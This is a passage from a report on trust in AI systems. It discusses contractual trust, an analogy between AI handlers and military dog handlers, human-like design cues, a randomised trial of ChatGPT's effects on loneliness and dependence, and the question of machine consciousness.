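The dispute is therefore partly about the word "trust". Warranted trust in a contract is close to what this report calls calibrated reliance, and the test is useful under either name. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that believing a contract will hold doesn't make the belief appropriate, so the clerk still needs evidence about the system.

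But trust between people also covers what no contract mentions. A nurse who leaves a patient with a colleague expects her to deal sensibly with a fire alarm, a crying relative or a mistake in the notes, though they discussed none of these. *Trust in AI* (2022), which develops the contractual approach, describes a model's trustworthiness as the estimated likelihood that it will succeed on the contract, and concedes that the tasks in a contract may be underspecified. Tasks in cooperation usually are. A hospital that gives an agent open-ended work can't score the agent against an incomplete contract or count on its good will to fill the gaps.

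### Handlers and their dogs

Working dogs also fill gaps in their instructions, and people trust them even though nobody can see into their minds. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, uses military dogs as a model for AI systems whose workings are hidden, particularly systems used in war. Wood wants people to think of themselves as "handlers" of such systems, not users.

A dog handler knows her dog because she has trained with it. She may sense that it is about to misbehave without being able to say how she knows, while an expert in animal psychology who has never met the dog might miss the signs. Similarly, Wood would involve handlers while engineers are still training an AI system, and have them try to trick it to learn where it fails. When the system is in use, the handler decides whether conditions are safe enough to let it act, and is responsible for what it does. Afterwards, she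 helps technicians find out what went wrong.

Wood relies on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people use "trust" for four qualities: being reliable, capable, ethical and sincere. Wood thinks a hidden system could show all of these except sincerity. For example, people might reasonably call a weapon system ethical if it always holds back when civilians are near. But testers can count how often it holds back, so this restraint requires no more good will than accuracy does. Sincerity is harder to replace with a measurement, and Wood doubts that an AI could be sincere.

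Wood also describes where the comparison with dogs fails. When a dog is frightened, only that dog makes a mistake, whereas a fault in a networked AI system can affect many machines at once. Handlers may also become too attached. Wood cites reports of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a bomb-disposal robot, even though armies use such robots to spare people such risks. One remedy Wood suggests is to let handlers get to know a program that can move between robots, which would make each robot easier to sacrifice.

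A software update can also make a handler's experience outdated overnight, which doesn't happen with a dog, so her intuitions need testing too. Before each run, she could write down whether she expects the system to fail, and her commander could compare her predictions with the results.

The most debatable part of the proposal is that handlers should view the system as a teammate, although Wood accepts that it isn't an agent. Wood argues that people who see an unpredictable system as a mere tool will be careless with it. But people can be careful with something without seeing it as a teammate, as a ship's captain is with the sea. The proposal's useful parts (shared training, watchfulness and clear responsibility) all come from the handler's role, while calling the system a teammate encourages the attitude that led a soldier to run into gunfire for a robot.

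The comparison also assumes that a machine, like a dog, has experiences and can be attached to a person, which Schmidt and Loidolt would deny. A handler's bond with her dog makes sense partly because the dog has these capacities. She lacks that reason if she takes the same attitude toward a machine.

### How human-like design produces trust

*Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* distinguishes the human-like features that designers build into a machine from the human properties that people attribute to it. A designer can give a medication robot a calm voice, but it is the nurse who infers that the robot is attentive. According to *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function*, people respond to such cues automatically and often overestimate them. A smiling robot, for instance, seems sociable because it reminds people of a nice person.

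A person's calm and attentive manner may be some evidence of care, because the same person speaks to the patient and measures the dose. Different teams may have designed a robot's voice and its dosing software. In that case, improving the voice makes the nurse more confident in the robot without making the dose more accurate.

Such a cue is weak evidence that a system is reliable. Suppose half of all systems for drafting discharge letters make mistakes in 0.2 per cent of letters, the other half make mistakes in 3 per cent, and friendly manners are equally common in both groups. A clerk using a friendly system still has only a 50 per cent chance of having one of the more accurate ones. If she instead checks 100 independent letters thoroughly and finds no mistakes, the chance rises to about 95 per cent.

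A polished design may be some evidence, though weak, that a model is good, because a company with a large budget can pay for both. But Jacovi and colleagues point out that trust based on the design would stay the same if the model got worse. They cite a study by Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface could increase doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy.

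Damiano and Dumouchel (2018), in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, defend human-like design. They argue that people can treat a machine as if it had a mind without holding a false belief. A friend who lends you a jigsaw and warns you that it's "a bit temperamental" is telling you to handle it with care; he doesn't think the saw has moods. Similarly, they say, anthropomorphism is mainly a tool for interacting rather than a description of the world.

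Damiano and Dumouchel use this idea to answer the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who regards social robots as a "cheating" technology because they offer an illusion of affection. They object that this condemns every social robot, including those that help autistic children practise social skills. They also reject the assumption that an emotion is primarily a private inner state. They argue that emotional expressions help two parties adjust to each other, and that a robot's expressions can do this even if the robot feels nothing.

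Damiano and Dumouchel are right that people can talk to a robot as if it had moods without being deceived. However, the jigsaw example supports only some human-like descriptions. Calling the saw "temperamental" makes the borrower more careful because the word accurately describes how the saw behaves. A robot's warm smile may make a nurse less careful without giving her any information about the robot's faults. Damiano and Dumouchel also concede that treating a machine as an agent often leads people to believe it has mental states.

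Schmidt and Loidolt reply that this defence replaces their question, whether a machine is the kind of thing people can properly trust, with the question of whether trust makes the interaction successful. A designer can take both questions seriously by choosing human-like signals that carry information. For instance, a robot could hesitate and sound unsure when its software calculates a high chance of error, provided tests show that the hesitation predicts mistakes.

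### Four weeks with a chatbot

Companies design companion chatbots to act as friends or romantic partners. Trust and reliability are especially hard to tell apart with these chatbots, because their users may have no task at which the chatbot could measurably fail. General chatbots can play a similar role, which researchers from MIT and OpenAI studied in a four-week randomised trial (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*).

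The 981 participants agreed to talk to ChatGPT, running the model GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions: text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice. They also assigned each person personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice, making nine groups. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, adds that participants received $100 and that the team registered its main questions in advance.

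The trial measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use with harmful results. On average, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change.

The study can compare the three versions because it assigned people to them at random. The table gives the estimated differences from the text version for people who spent the same time with the chatbot. Negative numbers mean better outcomes than with text.

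| Outcome | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loneliness, from 1 to 4 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence, from 1 to 5 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use, from 1 to 5 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

People who used text ended up more dependent than people who used the engaging voice, even though that voice sounded the most human. The differences are small, but they are evidence against the idea that a more human-like machine always makes people more dependent. People who used text also revealed more about themselves, perhaps because typing is more private than speaking.

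Sounding human is also different from writing like a caring person. An automated classifier rated 47 per cent of the text chatbot's messages as empathetic, compared with 43 per cent for the engaging voice and 29 per cent for the neutral one. Removing the voice to discourage attachment might therefore leave the more important cause, empathetic wording, in place.

The voices' advantages faded among people who used them for longer each day. Across all the groups, heavier users finished the trial lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than lighter users, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, averaging from 1 to 28 minutes a day, so loneliness may have led to heavier use as well as resulted from it.

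People who said they trusted the chatbot more, or who saw it as a friend, tended to be more dependent on it at the end of the study. The researchers treat these results as ideas for further study because they asked about trust only at the end, and dependence may have produced the trust. They also didn't test whether the people who trusted the chatbot most had received the most accurate answers. But all participants used the same underlying model, so the differences in trust probably had more to do with the users and their conversations than with the model's reliability.

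Most participants had never used a companion chatbot, so the results may not hold for people who seek one out. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) studied active users and found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. People who used the chatbots more had smaller social networks, but they may have turned to a chatbot because they had few friends. One group, labelled "fulfilled dependent users", had some of the most problematic use. A user can evidently be content with a chatbot and still depend on it in an unhealthy way, so satisfaction is poor evidence that trusting the chatbot is good for the user.

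### If a machine were conscious

A conscious machine could be an end in itself, so people who expected work from it would also owe it consideration. They could trust it as they trust a person without mistaking what kind of thing it is, but doing so might still be unwise, because it could be indifferent or hostile. Schmidt and Loidolt argue that, to be a social partner, it would also need empathy and its own interest in the shared goal. As of the end of 2026, researchers have no agreed test for consciousness in a machine. They disagree about whether experience requires a living body, as Searle thought, or only the right way of processing information. A chatbot's statement that it has feelings can't settle the question, because chatbots learn from text in which people describe their own feelings. Even if the question were settled, the hospital would still have to do much of the checking it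 does now, because a conscious machine with good intentions could still get a dose wrong.
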